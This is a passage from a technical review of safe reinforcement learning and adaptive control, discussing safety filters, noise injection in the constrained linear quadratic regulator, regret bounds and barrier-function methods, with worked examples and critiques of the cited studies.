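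All three set-ups collected the same number of samples, so shorter training does not explain the slower progress. Pollack does not report how many samples were unusable because of interventions. The set-ups also explored differently. Without a filter, the learner saw new states by starting from random positions, while the filtered learners ran continuously and received occasional random inputs.

A fourth set-up, with the curriculum but no filter, would have shown how much SHERPA contributed to the best result. Its contribution may have been small, since the earlier curriculum runs had no crashes without a filter.

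### The quadrotor test

The second experiment used a simulated Parrot AR 2.0 quadrotor with nonlinear dynamics. The learner had to keep it level in pitch and roll, with both angles within 30 degrees and the forward and sideways speeds within 3 metres per second. It first learned pitch control while a supervisor handled roll and yaw, then learned roll control as well. The learner's policy began the first stage as a copy of a stabilising law for pitch, so it was already stable near hover.

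The uncertainty concerned blade flapping, the tilting of the rotor discs as the drone moves through the air. Two constants describe its effect, each known to within ±25%. The rotation equations use their product, which can lie between 56% and 156% of its nominal value. The filter predicted with two models, one for each end of this range. It could try up to 3 inputs per step and 5 backup attempts per input.

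The curriculum led to a lower policy error and fewer violations than learning both axes at once. Pollack again explains this by the policy used in the prediction. When the drone learns both axes at once, it starts with a weak supervisor law in the loop, and uncertainty spreads through pitch and roll at the same time. The curriculum confines the uncertainty to the pitch axis during the first stage, and the stronger policy learned there then reduces its effect.

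This fits the small example, where the weak feedback law left too much spread. The policies were stable in both set-ups, so the extra violations did not come from an unstable learner. But the study is a proof of concept, with perfect sensors, motors that respond instantly and no wind.

### How much a sample of models covers

An interval model with correct bounds contains every possible system, whereas the true system may do something that none of ten sampled models predicts. Pollack accepts that the guarantee then holds only with some probability, which depends on how extreme the true constants are within the assumed range.

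A short calculation gives a sense of the risk. Suppose that nature draws the true value of one constant from the same distribution as the n models. The true value is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, and it falls outside the sampled range only if it is the lowest or the highest. The probability that the samples span it is therefore

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The probability that the models span the true value of a constant is 82% for 10 models and 33% for 2. With six independent constants, 10 models span all six true values with a probability of (9/11)⁶, or about 30%.

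These figures are an illustration and do not describe the chain experiment. The thesis does not state explicitly where the true spring and damper constants lay within the ± 25%, but in its experiments with interval models the intervals were centred on the true values. If the same holds for the sampled models, the samples miss a constant only when all ten fall on the same side of its true value, which has a 1 in 512 chance. They would then span all six constants about 99% of the time. An engineer with a real machine cannot count on the true values being centred, because they are unknown.

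The 33% does not apply to the quadrotor either, because its two models were the ends of the range, not random draws. Even with models at the ends, the true state can fall outside their predictions after several steps. In the small system with a in 1.2 ± 0.25 and u = −1.2x, both extreme models predict that a state of 0.3 will move to 0.019 in two steps, but if a is 1.2 the state reaches 0. The error is harmless here, but in a system that can resonate, a stiffness in the middle of the range may produce the largest swing.

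### Estimating the model online

All these filters use a fixed range for the constants. De Buysscher and colleagues let the range come from measurements instead. Their program needs to know only how many states and inputs the system has, and it assumes that the system is linear. It collects recent states and inputs as the rows of a matrix P and the states that followed them in b, and then computes the least-squares estimate

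θ̂ = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀb.

The remaining differences between prediction and measurement give an uncertainty for each estimated constant, and SHERPA uses these uncertainties in its search. The program updates the model more often than the policy. It generates backups differently from the original SHERPA. In most attempts it randomly changes the numbers in the learner's current policy, and in the others it draws a completely random policy.

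The formula works only if the matrix PᵀP has an inverse, and PᵀP is the same sum of products φφᵀ that appears in the definition of persistent excitation. A controller without added noise can easily violate this condition. Suppose the input's effect is also unknown, so that x' = a·x + b·u, where b is now a single constant. Under u = −1.2x, the data determine only a − 1.2b. The pairs a = 1.2, b = 1 and a = 2.4, b = 2 both give zero, so no amount of data collected under this law can distinguish them. De Buysscher and colleagues therefore add random noise to the learner's input. The learner also needs this noise because it estimates the costs of its actions by least squares.

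#### Results on the masses

The first test system was again an unstable three-mass chain, with one negative spring constant and one negative damping constant. The outer mass had to follow a sine wave while actuators applied at most 5 newtons to each mass. The curriculum had three stages of 50 seconds each. The researchers added measurement noise to provoke bad policy updates, because without it the curriculum alone kept the chain safe, leaving no unsafe behavior for the filter to prevent.

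When the learner started directly on the full chain without a filter, two policy updates drove the actuators to their limits, and the masses moved far outside the safe region. With both the curriculum and the filter, learning was stable, the outer mass followed its reference, and the estimated uncertainty fell over the run. Because the two runs differed in both the curriculum and the filter, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

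During the third stage, the first model estimate became available only after 5.8 seconds. Until then, SHERPA was switched off because it had no model to predict with, and only the inherited policy and the short duration protected the system. The paper describes this gap as the method's major drawback. By Pollack's definition, learning has to be safe from the first moment, so the method needs either a system that can stay safe on its own for a few seconds or a rough model to start with.

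#### Results on the quadrotor

The second test used a quadrotor model linearised around hover, with eight state variables. The learner took over yaw, roll, pitch and altitude one after another, while a supervisor controlled the rest. The researchers computed the supervisor's gains with a standard optimal-control method that requires a model, so the complete set-up was less of a black box than the learning program alone.

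Roll and pitch had to stay within 30 degrees. Without a curriculum or filter, the learner found no stabilising policy in 170 seconds, and both angles were constantly outside their limits. With the curriculum alone, roll and pitch still crossed the limits while the learner was gaining control. With SHERPA active at these two stages, both angles stayed within the limits throughout. This is clearer evidence for the filter than the chain provides, although the study shows individual runs without statistics over many trials. The search was also very slow. Simulating 40 seconds of the pitch stage took more than three hours on a 2013 laptop.

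The noise had to meet stricter requirements on the drone than on the chain. Learning converged poorly with low-frequency noise, so the researchers used bands starting at 50 hertz. Fast noise also moves the drone only slightly towards its limits. At the study's moment of inertia, a torque of 5 newton metres that alternates 50 times a second moves the roll angle by about 0.06 degrees to either side. If it alternated once a second, the same torque would turn the drone over. The model leaves out the rotors' delay, and real rotors may not be able to follow such fast changes.

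#### When interventions remove the excitation

SHERPA made learning less efficient on the quadrotor, which De Buysscher and colleagues attribute to the order of the components. The program adds noise to the learner's input before the filter checks it. When the filter intervenes, it replaces the noise along with the input, and a backup may run for many steps or lead straight into another. Meanwhile, the learner and the model estimator both lack excitation, so the model becomes more uncertain, backups become harder to find, and the filter intervenes more often. The researchers describe a "snowball effect" on both safety and learning.

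This is an example, in a working controller, of the loop in which model uncertainty leads to interventions and interventions in turn affect the uncertainty. The study diagnoses this loop but does not measure it, since it does not plot the intervention rate against the model's uncertainty. On the mass-spring-damper chain, the uncertainty shrank even though the filter was active.

The program estimates the model from a sliding window of recent measurements, which probably contributes to the loop because a long backup pushes well-excited data out of the window. The study assumes that the constants do not change, so older data remain valid. An estimator that kept the older data would not lose information during a backup, much as the set of possible parameters in Lu and Cannon's method never grows.

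De Buysscher and colleagues instead propose treating the noise as a further uncertainty in SHERPA's predictions. The filter could then look for backups that remain safe with the noise added, and the system would continue to receive excitation during an intervention. This would widen the prediction, however, making each backup harder to find.

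## Injecting excitation while keeping the constraints

Before De Buysscher and colleagues proposed planning for exploration noise in advance, *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do so for linear systems. Its controller keeps the system within its limits even with the noise added, so no filter has to intervene and the data always contain the excitation. However, the controller must reserve part of the permitted range for the noise.

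### A controller that leaves room for noise

The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory. The system follows

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

where A and B are matrices and w is a disturbance such as wind. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which grows with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the control effort. If the engineer knows A and B, the best controller has the form u = Kx, and a standard formula gives the matrix K. In the constrained version, the state and the input must also stay within fixed limits. Dean and colleagues require this for every disturbance whose components lie between −σ_w and σ_w. They do not know A and B, but they have estimates and bounds on the estimates' errors.

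Their procedure has four steps:

1. Design a controller that respects the limits for every model within the error bounds, with room left for noise.
2. Run it for T steps, adding a random number between −σ_η and σ_η to each input.
3. Estimate A and B from the recorded states and inputs by least squares.
4. Design a new controller with the smaller error bounds and without noise.

The first step is to describe the controlled system by its responses, meaning how much a disturbance from t steps ago still moves the state today. If the system starts at rest, the largest possible deviation is σ_w times the sum of the absolute responses, and this must stay below the limit. Finding the best set of responses is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. Searching for K directly is harder because the state depends on powers of A + BK.

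An error in the model acts like an additional disturbance, because it moves the next state away from the prediction. If τ < 1 bounds how strongly a disturbance feeds back through this error, the total disturbance grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − τ). The injected noise also reaches the state, through B, and uses up the same margin as model error. The design therefore replaces σ_w with σ_w + σ_η‖B‖, where ‖B‖ measures the largest effect of the input on any state variable.

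### How noise affects learning speed and margin

Dean and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after a minimum number of steps, the error in A and B is at most proportional to

(σ_w/σ_η) · C_u · √((n + m)/T),

apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of state variables, m is the number of inputs, and C_u measures how strongly the controller reacts to disturbances. Doubling the noise halves this bound, or gives the same bound in a quarter of the time. To keep the proof simple, they assume that the noise is no larger than the disturbance. The bound also contains properties of the true system, so an engineer cannot calculate it beforehand. For practical error bars, Dean and colleagues point to bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on resampled data.

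A system with two unknown constants shows both effects. Let x' = a·x + b·u + w, with true values a = 1.2 and b = 1, and suppose the engineer knows each constant to within ±0.1. The disturbance stays within ±0.05 and the actuator can deliver |u| ≤ 0.4. The controller is u = −1.2x + η, with noise η between −s and s, which gives

x' = (a − 1.2b)x + bη + w.

The bracket is at most 0.22 in absolute value, so a state that starts at 0 always stays within (1.1s + 0.05)/(1 − 0.22). If the noise and the disturbance are both uniformly distributed, the least-squares estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.05/(s√T). Without the noise, the standard error is infinite, because data from u = −1.2x alone cannot separate a from b.

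| Noise s | Largest possible input | Steps until the standard error of b is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.16 | about 6,900 |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | about 1,700 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | about 430 |

At s = 0.12, the noise and the controller's reaction to it use the whole input range. If the engineer knows a and b only to within ±0.2, the largest permissible noise is 0.082, and the same accuracy takes about 930 steps. At ±0.3, the figures are 0.04 and 3,900 steps. Beyond about ±0.39, this controller could exceed the input limit even without noise. Greater uncertainty therefore slows the learning that would reduce it, but learning continues as long as some noise is permissible.

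Dean and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the input changes the velocity. Both state variables had to stay within ±8 and the input within ±4. The disturbance was at most 0.1, and the initial errors in A and B were also 0.1. During learning, the injected noise was as large as 0.5, five times the maximum disturbance, which put it outside the theorem's simplifying assumption. The noise raised the disturbance that the controller had to withstand from 0.1 to at least 0.6 and took up an eighth of the available input.

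Over 400 trials, the estimation errors decreased with time. With errors of 0.001 and no noise, the redesigned controller could operate closer to the limits. Dean and colleagues also looked for the largest noise that still allowed a safe design. This maximum fell as they narrowed the permitted range of states and rose as the model became more accurate.

### When the first design fails

The method needs an initial model accurate enough for the optimisation to find a controller that is guaranteed to be safe. Dean and colleagues consider any safety guarantee impossible without such prior knowledge. If the initial errors are too large, the optimisation has no solution and learning cannot begin. A safe controller may still exist in that case, because the design adds up worst cases that may never occur together.

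If the design fails, an engineer can try again with less noise. Another option, which Li, Das and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, is to collect data with a safe policy, if one is already available, until the model is accurate enough for the design to succeed.

Dean and colleagues bound the extra control cost of the redesigned controller by comparing it with a controller that satisfies even tighter limits, so the bound applies only if such a controller exists. In the double-integrator example, none existed for model errors of 0.05 or more, while at 0.03 or less the cost was close to optimal. Safe learning had been possible with errors of 0.1, so a model can be accurate enough for safe learning but not for the cost bound to apply.

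### The cost of learning under constraints

Dean and colleagues improve their controller only after the learning phase ends, whereas Li and colleagues update theirs while the system runs, without restarts. Li and colleagues evaluate their method by regret, which is the total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost per step of the best safe linear controller. Finding that controller would require knowing A and B exactly. They compare against the best linear controller because nobody has an efficient way to compute the best controller of any form under constraints, even for a known system.

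They prove that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Without constraints, the best algorithms achieve √T, and no algorithm can do better in general. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the average extra cost per step would be ten times higher with constraints if the hidden constants were equal. But T^(2/3) is only an upper bound, so it does not show that constraints necessarily slow down learning.

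The T^(3/4) regret comes from the margin by which Li and colleagues tighten the constraints. The margin has one part proportional to the model error r, another proportional to the noise level η, and two smaller parts that cover approximations and changes of policy. The regret per step is then roughly η + r, and r shrinks like 1/(η√T). If the noise stays on throughout, the best compromise is η = T^(−1/4), which makes both terms equal and gives a total regret of T · T^(−1/4) = T^(3/4).

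They improve on this by switching the noise off most of the time. Applying constant noise for T^(2/3) steps adds about T^(2/3) to the regret and leaves a model error of about T^(−1/3). The remaining steps, nearly T of them, then add about T · T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3) more. The algorithm works in episodes of doubling length, each with a noisy phase followed by a quiet one, so it does not need to know T in advance.

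When the controller is updated, a sudden switch between policies can violate a constraint even if each policy is safe on its own, because the state still carries the effects of the old policy. Li and colleagues therefore change the policy gradually, passing through an intermediate one that is safe under both the old and the new model estimates.

The guarantee also depends on the initial model. Some linear policy must keep the true system within its limits by a margin, and the regret bound requires that tightening the constraints to account for initial model error use at most a quarter of that margin.

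### Faster rates and weaker assumptions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reached the rate of √T under constraints, but with different restrictions.

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) treats systems with one state variable and one input. Its constraints apply to the expected next state, before the random disturbance. The algorithm first explores for about √T steps, using a known safe controller and adding small random changes to its input. It then uses the best controller for the estimated model. If that controller's input would violate a constraint under some model that is still plausible, the algorithm applies the nearest admissible input instead, as a safety filter would.

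If the disturbances are small compared with the limits, corrections are rare and barely affect performance. If the disturbances are large, the algorithm corrects its input in a constant share of all steps, and Schiffer and Janson prove that these corrections speed up learning. In the small system from above, for example, data collected under u = −0.8x determine only the combination a − 0.8b. Suppose a filter keeps the expected next state at or below 0.2. For every x above 0.5 it then applies u = 0.2 − 1.2x, and these points lie off the line u = −0.8x. The combined data therefore separate a from b without any added noise.

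This is the opposite of the "snowball effect" on De Buysscher and colleagues' quadrotor, where the filter could take over for many steps at a time. The filter here changes a single input as little as possible. However, the proof covers only two unknown constants and relies on large random disturbances to push the state into the region where corrections occur.

In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) prove the √T rate for any number of state variables. They assume normally distributed disturbances, which are unbounded, so no controller could satisfy hard limits. They instead use chance constraints, which require each limit to hold with at least a chosen probability at every step. At 99%, a run of a million steps may contain about 10,000 violations of a single limit.

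The algorithm picks the policy that would perform best under an optimistic estimate from the data. It then blends this policy with a known safe controller until the limits hold even under a pessimistic estimate. As data accumulate, the two estimates converge and the policy needs less blending. Whether √T regret is possible for hard limits with several state variables remains open.

| Study | State variables | Limits | Regret | Needed at the start |
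|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | any number | on state and input, for every bounded disturbance | T^(2/3) | a small enough set of possible models |
| Schiffer and Janson | one | on the expected next state | √T | a set of possible models and a safe controller for exploring |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | any number | on state and input, with a chosen probability at each step | √T | a stabilising controller that leaves some margin |

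*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) addresses the last column of the table. Its method needs no informative initial data, no stabilising controller and no set of states already known to be safe. At each step, it chooses inputs that balance the predicted control cost against the information they would provide, subject to output limits that must hold with high probability. It begins with cautious inputs and allows less cautious ones as the set of plausible models shrinks.

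The method still requires a normal distribution describing the engineer's prior beliefs about the system. It also requires the system to be stable by itself, which excludes machines like Pollack's three-mass chain. For a stable linear system, switching off the input is a simple backup policy, so the method avoids the hardest part of the problem.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends safe exploration to unknown nonlinear systems with bounded noise. The aim is to learn the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in a single run without resets, while satisfying the constraints with high probability, and then to maximise the reward.

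### Interventions when a robot seeks information

Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, counted how often a safety filter had to intervene when a controller deliberately sought informative data, which regret bounds do not measure. They simulated a robot moving near a human who walked towards a goal and was repelled by the robot, more strongly at close range. The robot estimated the human's behaviour from observations. The safety filter changed the robot's input as little as possible to keep a minimum distance from the human, plus a margin that grew with the uncertainty about the human's next position.

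The robot followed one of three strategies. The information-seeking robot moved towards situations where its model was most uncertain, the cautious robot avoided them, and the neutral robot simply headed for its own goal. Pandya and Liu ran each strategy for 100 time steps from 10 random starting situations.

The experiment was repeated with four kinds of uncertainty about the human. In the first, the robot did not know how the human moved when left alone. In the second, it did not know how the human reacted to the robot, and in the third it knew neither. In the fourth, the robot had a neural network trained on a human who reacted more strongly than the one it met, so it had to adjust the network's last layer during the run.

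| What the robot had to learn | Information-seeking | Cautious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's own movement | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 1.7 |
| The human's reaction to the robot | 19.7 ± 2.3 | 0.9 ± 0.09 | 6.3 ± 2.0 |
| Both | 13.2 ± 3.5 | 4.5 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 1.4 |
| Last layer of the neural network | 7.2 ± 1.3 | 4.6 ± 2.5 | 4.2 ± 1.8 |

With the neural network, the filter intervened an average of 7.2 times per run for the information-seeking robot, compared with 4.6 for the cautious robot and 4.2 for the neutral one. The gap was much larger when the robot had to learn only the human's reaction, because it could observe that reaction best at close range, where the filter was most active. When the robot had to learn only how the human moved alone, its position did not affect the data, and the three strategies had similar numbers of interventions.

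The ± values are hard to interpret. Pandya and Liu label them standard deviations, but ten whole-number counts with an average of 0.9 cannot have a standard deviation below 0.3. The values could be standard errors, which the study's graphs use, or variances. If they are standard errors, the difference between 7.2 and 4.2 is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The difference between 19.7 and 6.3 is clear under either reading.

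The information-seeking robot learned a better model when the human's reaction was uncertain. Pandya and Liu tested the learned models on new situations, and this robot had the lowest prediction error with both the linear models and the neural network. They measured prediction error rather than parameter error, so the study does not show that the robot learned the parameters faster. With the neural network, the error on new situations rose slightly during the run, probably because the network adapted to recent data and lost some of what it had learned earlier.

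A model could predict accurately during a run and still be inaccurate, as in Oveissi and Goel's simulation. When only the human's reaction was uncertain, the cautious robot quickly reached a low prediction error by moving away from the human. It then hardly influenced the human, and its model predicted poorly in new situations.

The filter reduced the benefit of seeking information. It made the learned models worse in most of the cases where the human's reaction was uncertain, and the information-seeking robot's model worsened most. In the main experiments, the human barely reacted to a robot outside the minimum distance, so the filter kept the robot away from the most informative positions. When Pandya and Liu more than doubled the strength of the reaction, the robot could observe it from a permitted distance, and the filter no longer had a significant effect on the model. In that setting,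 the information-seeking robot also had more safe next states to choose from than the neutral one, because its better model allowed a smaller safety margin.

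## Learning parameters with barrier functions and limited excitation

Dean and colleagues' controller reserves part of the permitted range for injected noise. Barrier functions can keep a system safe without such noise, even while the estimates of its constants are still wrong. The control barrier functions described earlier are zero at the edge of the safe set, but some of the functions below grow without limit there, so the state cannot reach the edge while the function's value stays finite.

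### Turning a bounded state into an unbounded one

Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, treat systems of the form

ẋ = f(x)θ + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The functions f and g are known, and θ contains the unknown constants. Each component of the state must stay between a lower limit L < 0 and an upper limit U > 0. The barrier transformation replaces each component x by

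s = ln[U(L − x) / (L(U − x))].

The new variable s is 0 at x = 0 and goes to minus infinity as x approaches L and to plus infinity as x approaches U. With limits of ±1, x = 0.9 becomes s = 2.9 and x = 0.99 becomes s = 5.3. A controller that keeps s within any finite bound therefore keeps x within its limits, so the learner can solve an unconstrained problem.

The transformation guarantees safety only if s is proved to stay bounded, and in this method the proof depends on learning θ. Mahmud and colleagues give the example ẋ = x + x²u, with x limited to ±0.5. Under the control law u = −x, any nonzero x that starts within the limits moves towards 1 or −1 and crosses a limit, so s reaches infinity in finite time.

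### Storing data so that excitation need not last

Concurrent learning updates the parameter estimate from stored data as well as the latest measurement. Mahmud and colleagues' version stores integrals. If y(s) is the regressor in the transformed coordinates, the program computes

Y(t) = ∫ y(s) dt and Y_f(t) = ∫ YᵀY dt.

It subtracts the known effect of the input from the change in s, which leaves Yθ. Integrating Yᵀ times this remainder gives a second stored quantity, X_f, which equals Y_f θ. The estimate θ̂ then follows

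dθ̂/dt = βY_fᵀ(X_f − Y_f θ̂),

where the matrix β sets the learning speed. No step requires a measurement of ẋ.

Here, the matrix Y_f must have full rank at some time T, which means the stored data contain information about every combination of parameters. Persistent excitation would instead require informative data in every time window. The smallest eigenvalue of Y_f never decreases, so the matrix keeps full rank even if later data are uninformative. De Buysscher and colleagues' sliding window, by contrast, can lose informative data during a long backup.

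In the earlier system x' = a·x + b·u, data collected under u = −1.2x alone cannot separate a from b. If the store holds one pair from this law, (x, u) = (0.5, −0.6), and one other pair, (0.5, 0.1), the smallest eigenvalue of the summed products φφᵀ is 0.18. It stays at least that large however long the controller follows u = −1.2x afterwards.

The learner also uses simulation to get the varied data it needs to estimate future costs. It uses the estimated model to calculate the Bellman error at 100 chosen states, which the machine does not have to visit. This error is the amount by which the cost estimate violates the equation for optimal control. The chosen states must satisfy a condition similar to persistent excitation, which the program can check while running.

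### The stability result and its conditions

Mahmud and colleagues prove that s, the parameter error and the errors in the weights of the actor and critic are locally uniformly ultimately bounded. If these quantities start close enough to zero, they eventually stay within a fixed distance of it, although they need not reach it. The proof has four conditions on the gains and the data:

- The actor's gains must be large enough compared with the critic's: kₐ₁ + kₐ₂ ≥ C₁(k_c₁ + k_c₂).
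- The actor's gains and the critic's gain on simulated data must together outweigh the coupling between the two sets of errors. More varied simulated points make this easier.
- The smallest eigenvalue of Y_f(T) must be at least 1 + C₂r.
- The approximation errors must be small enough for the final bound to fit within the radius r.

Here r is the radius of the region the proof covers, and C₁ and C₂ collect other constants of the system and the design.

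Until time T, the proof relies on a fallback controller that keeps s bounded without requiring the value of θ. This is in effect a backup policy that works for every possible parameter value, so the method assumes what SHERPA has to search for. Mahmud and colleagues consider the fallback unnecessary in practice because Y_f reached full rank almost immediately in their simulations, at times of the order of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

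But full rank is weaker than the condition on the smallest eigenvalue. Y_f starts at zero and initially grows roughly as the cube of time. With the starting values of the first simulation, none of its eigenvalues can exceed about 5 × 10⁻¹² at time 10⁻⁵, while the proof requires the smallest to be at least 1. The simulations therefore used the learned controller during a period when the proof uses the fallback.

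### Two simulations

The first test system had two state variables, limited to (−7, 5) and (−5, 7), and started at (−6.5, 6.5), close to a limit for each variable. The second was a robot arm with two links and unknown friction. Both stayed within their limits while learning. Mahmud and colleagues then compared the final learned controllers with GPOPS II, a program that computes an optimal path offline from the true model.

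| | Two-state system | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| True constants | 1, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 5.3, 1.1, 8.45, 2.35 |
| Starting estimates | all 0 | all 5 |
| Cost with the learned controller | 71.84 | 95.15 |
| Cost with GPOPS II | 72.90 | 57.87 |

No controller can beat a true optimum, so the small difference in the first column must come from numerical approximation. On the arm, the learned controller's cost was 64% higher. Mahmud and colleagues suspect the functions they chose to represent the future cost did not suit the problem.

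For the arm, reducing the weight on simulated data from 10 to 1 raised the cost sharply, to 304.4, while doubling it to 20 lowered the cost slightly, to 92.7. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that small changes in the gains have little effect, but that the method is sensitive to the cost functions and the initial weights, which they chose by trial and error. A revised journal version with the same title (Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues, 2021) describes the parameter errors of the two-state system as converging to a small neighbourhood of zero, rather than to zero.

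### Separating safety from learning

Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, object that such methods make safety depend on successful learning. If the learned cost function also serves as the proof of safety, the proof holds only if learning converges, and convergence requires excitation that engineers cannot verify in practice. The barrier transformation also handles only separate lower and upper limits on each state variable, so it cannot describe a round obstacle.

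Their alternative is a Lyapunov-like control barrier function,

B(x) = (b(x) − b(0))²,

where b can be 1/h and h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. B is zero at the target and infinite at the edge. The controller adds the correction −c·g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ to the learned input, where c is a gain and ∇B is the gradient of B. The correction uses g but neither f nor θ. Near the edge it outweighs the system's own motion and the learned input, which both stay finite. The learner's weights only have to stay bounded, and the program enforces this directly. Safety therefore requires neither excitation nor correct parameters.

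For ẋ = θx + u with |x| < 1, taking h = 1 − x² and c = 0.01 gives the following corrections:

| x | Correction towards zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 37 |

If θ is 2 and the learner applies u = 1 at x = 0.9, the correction moves the state back, whereas the state would otherwise move outwards at 2.8. The controller changes the input slightly almost everywhere, so its intervention rate would be close to 100%. The size of the corrections is therefore a better measure of interference.

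These corrections affect the costs along the real path, so they can distort learning, as interventions did for Pollack and van Kampen's critic. Cohen and Belta therefore also train the critic on simulated states near the current one, where the learned policy acts without the correction. This gives the critic varied data without risk to the machine. But the simulation uses the estimated model, so information about θ still has to come from real measurements.

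Cohen and Belta also prove that the state and the learning errors are ultimately bounded, under conditions that nobody can verify in advance. Safety does not depend on these conditions. The bound loosens as the state nears the edge of the safe set and the corrections grow.

The method was tested on a nonlinear system with three unknown constants and a curved safe set. Under the learned policy alone, the state left the set several times. Adding the barrier to the learner's cost function eventually produced a safe policy, but only after a violation, because the state reached the edge of the set before the learner had converged. With the correction, the state never left the set.

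In another simulation, a robot had to go around a circular obstacle. A fixed controller that was optimal without the obstacle, combined with the same correction, got stuck behind it. The learning controller also stopped there at first, but its weights kept changing and the robot eventually got around the obstacle.

### Adapting faster near the edge

Cohen and Belta's correction does not use the parameter estimates. An adaptive control barrier function does, and it changes them in response to danger. Taylor and Ames introduced such functions in 2020. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, combines safety, stability and estimation for systems of the form

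ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + G(x)u,

where the length of the vector θ is at most a known number θ_max. The method uses a single energy function:

V_c = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃.

The logarithmic term goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set. V is a Lyapunov function, κ is its weight, θ̃ = θ̂ − θ is the parameter error, and the matrix Γ sets the speed of adaptation. The update law for θ̂ has one term for safety, one for stability, and one, with weight γ, that reduces the prediction error. The program also keeps θ̂ within θ_max.

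At each moment, the controller picks the input with the least effort that satisfies two conditions according to the current estimate:

- h may not fall faster than α(h).
- V must fall at least at the rate λV − δ.

The relaxation δ ≥ 0 loosens the stability condition but not the safety condition, so the controller can give up some stability when safety requires it. The penalty for doing so grows with δ².

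Consider ẋ = θ + u with h = 1 − x, α(h) = h and Γ = 1, leaving out the stability and prediction terms. If θ̂ is lower than θ, the controller allows inputs that are too large, and h can fall faster than intended. But the safety term raises θ̂ at a rate of 1/(h(1 + h)), which grows from 0.5 at h = 1 to 99 at h = 0.01, so the estimate becomes pessimistic before the state reaches the edge of the safe set.

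In this example the energy never grows faster than 1 per unit of time, so it cannot become infinite in finite time. Kamaldar's safety theorem uses the same argument and doesn't require persistent excitation. However, the minimum distance from the edge that this argument alone guarantees shrinks over time. If θ = 0.5 and the system starts with θ̂ = 0 and h = 1, the argument guarantees h ≥ 0.19 after one unit of time but only h ≥ 0.00002 after ten. A further theorem guarantees a constant margin if κ is large enough and, far from the target, the drive towards it outweighs the relaxation.

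With persistent excitation, Kamaldar states that the parameter error shrinks exponentially to zero. The relaxation then has a tighter bound,

δ ≤ c_u√(V/2ρ) + ‖φ‖·‖θ̃‖,

where φ measures the effect of the parameters on V, ρ is the penalty on relaxation and c_u bounds the control effort. Without convergence, the only general bound on ‖θ̃‖ is 2θ_max. As the error shrinks, the controller comes to behave like one with an exact model.

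The convergence claim needs qualification because the safety and stability terms in the update law do not vanish when the parameter error does. The claimed formula implies that an initially exact estimate stays exact, but these terms generally move it away from the true value. Kamaldar shows that bounded measurement noise leaves a bounded parameter error, and the same reasoning applies to these terms. The estimates should therefore settle near the true values, and closer to them for larger γ.

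### When caution becomes permanent

None of these safety proofs requires the parameter estimates to become more accurate, and successful control can prevent them from doing so. In the system ẋ = a·x + u, the constant a has no effect at the target x = 0. Suppose the estimate of a rose to 0.5 as the state approached the limit x = 1, while the true value is 0.2. Once the state returns to zero, measurements there cannot reveal the error.

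With h = 1 − x and α(h) = h, the controller would allow no input above −0.2 at x = 0.8, although the correct value of a allows 0.04. This unnecessary restriction becomes permanent only if the state stays where a has too little effect for the error to be noticeable, as happens when the learner has no reason to leave the target. If the learner pushes outwards, the state can get as far as x = 0.77, where a has a clear effect and the prediction error can correct the estimate.

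Kamaldar's cruise-control simulation shows that it can be avoided without persistent excitation. A 1,650-kilogram car with three unknown drag constants had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car. The margin h was the actual distance minus the required distance. Kamaldar compared the adaptive controller with a robust filter that allowed for the worst parameters within θ_max.

| | Robust filter | Adaptive controller |
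|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 2.81 m | 0.17 m |
| Average margin | 6.27 m | 0.53 m |

The adaptive estimates never converged to the true constants. In steady driving at the limit, the controller's margin in metres equals 1.8/1,650 times the amount by which it underestimates the total drag in newtons. The margin therefore depends on the constants only through their combined effect at the current speed, which is what steady driving reveals.

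Kamaldar also simulated a robot avoiding a round obstacle while an unknown wind pushed it sideways. The adaptive controller reached the target in 7.42 seconds, compared with 8.40 for the robust filter, and its estimates converged. Kamaldar attributes the convergence to the curved path, but the wind acts directly on both velocities at all times, so even a stationary robot would meet the formal condition. This makes the result weak evidence that safe operation provides enough excitation. The smallest margins, 0.04 for the adaptive controller and 0.42 for the robust filter, are differences of squared distances and correspond to about 4 millimetres and 5 centimetres from the obstacle. The adaptive path therefore leaves almost no room for errors in measuring the robot's position.

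### Assumptions behind the guarantees

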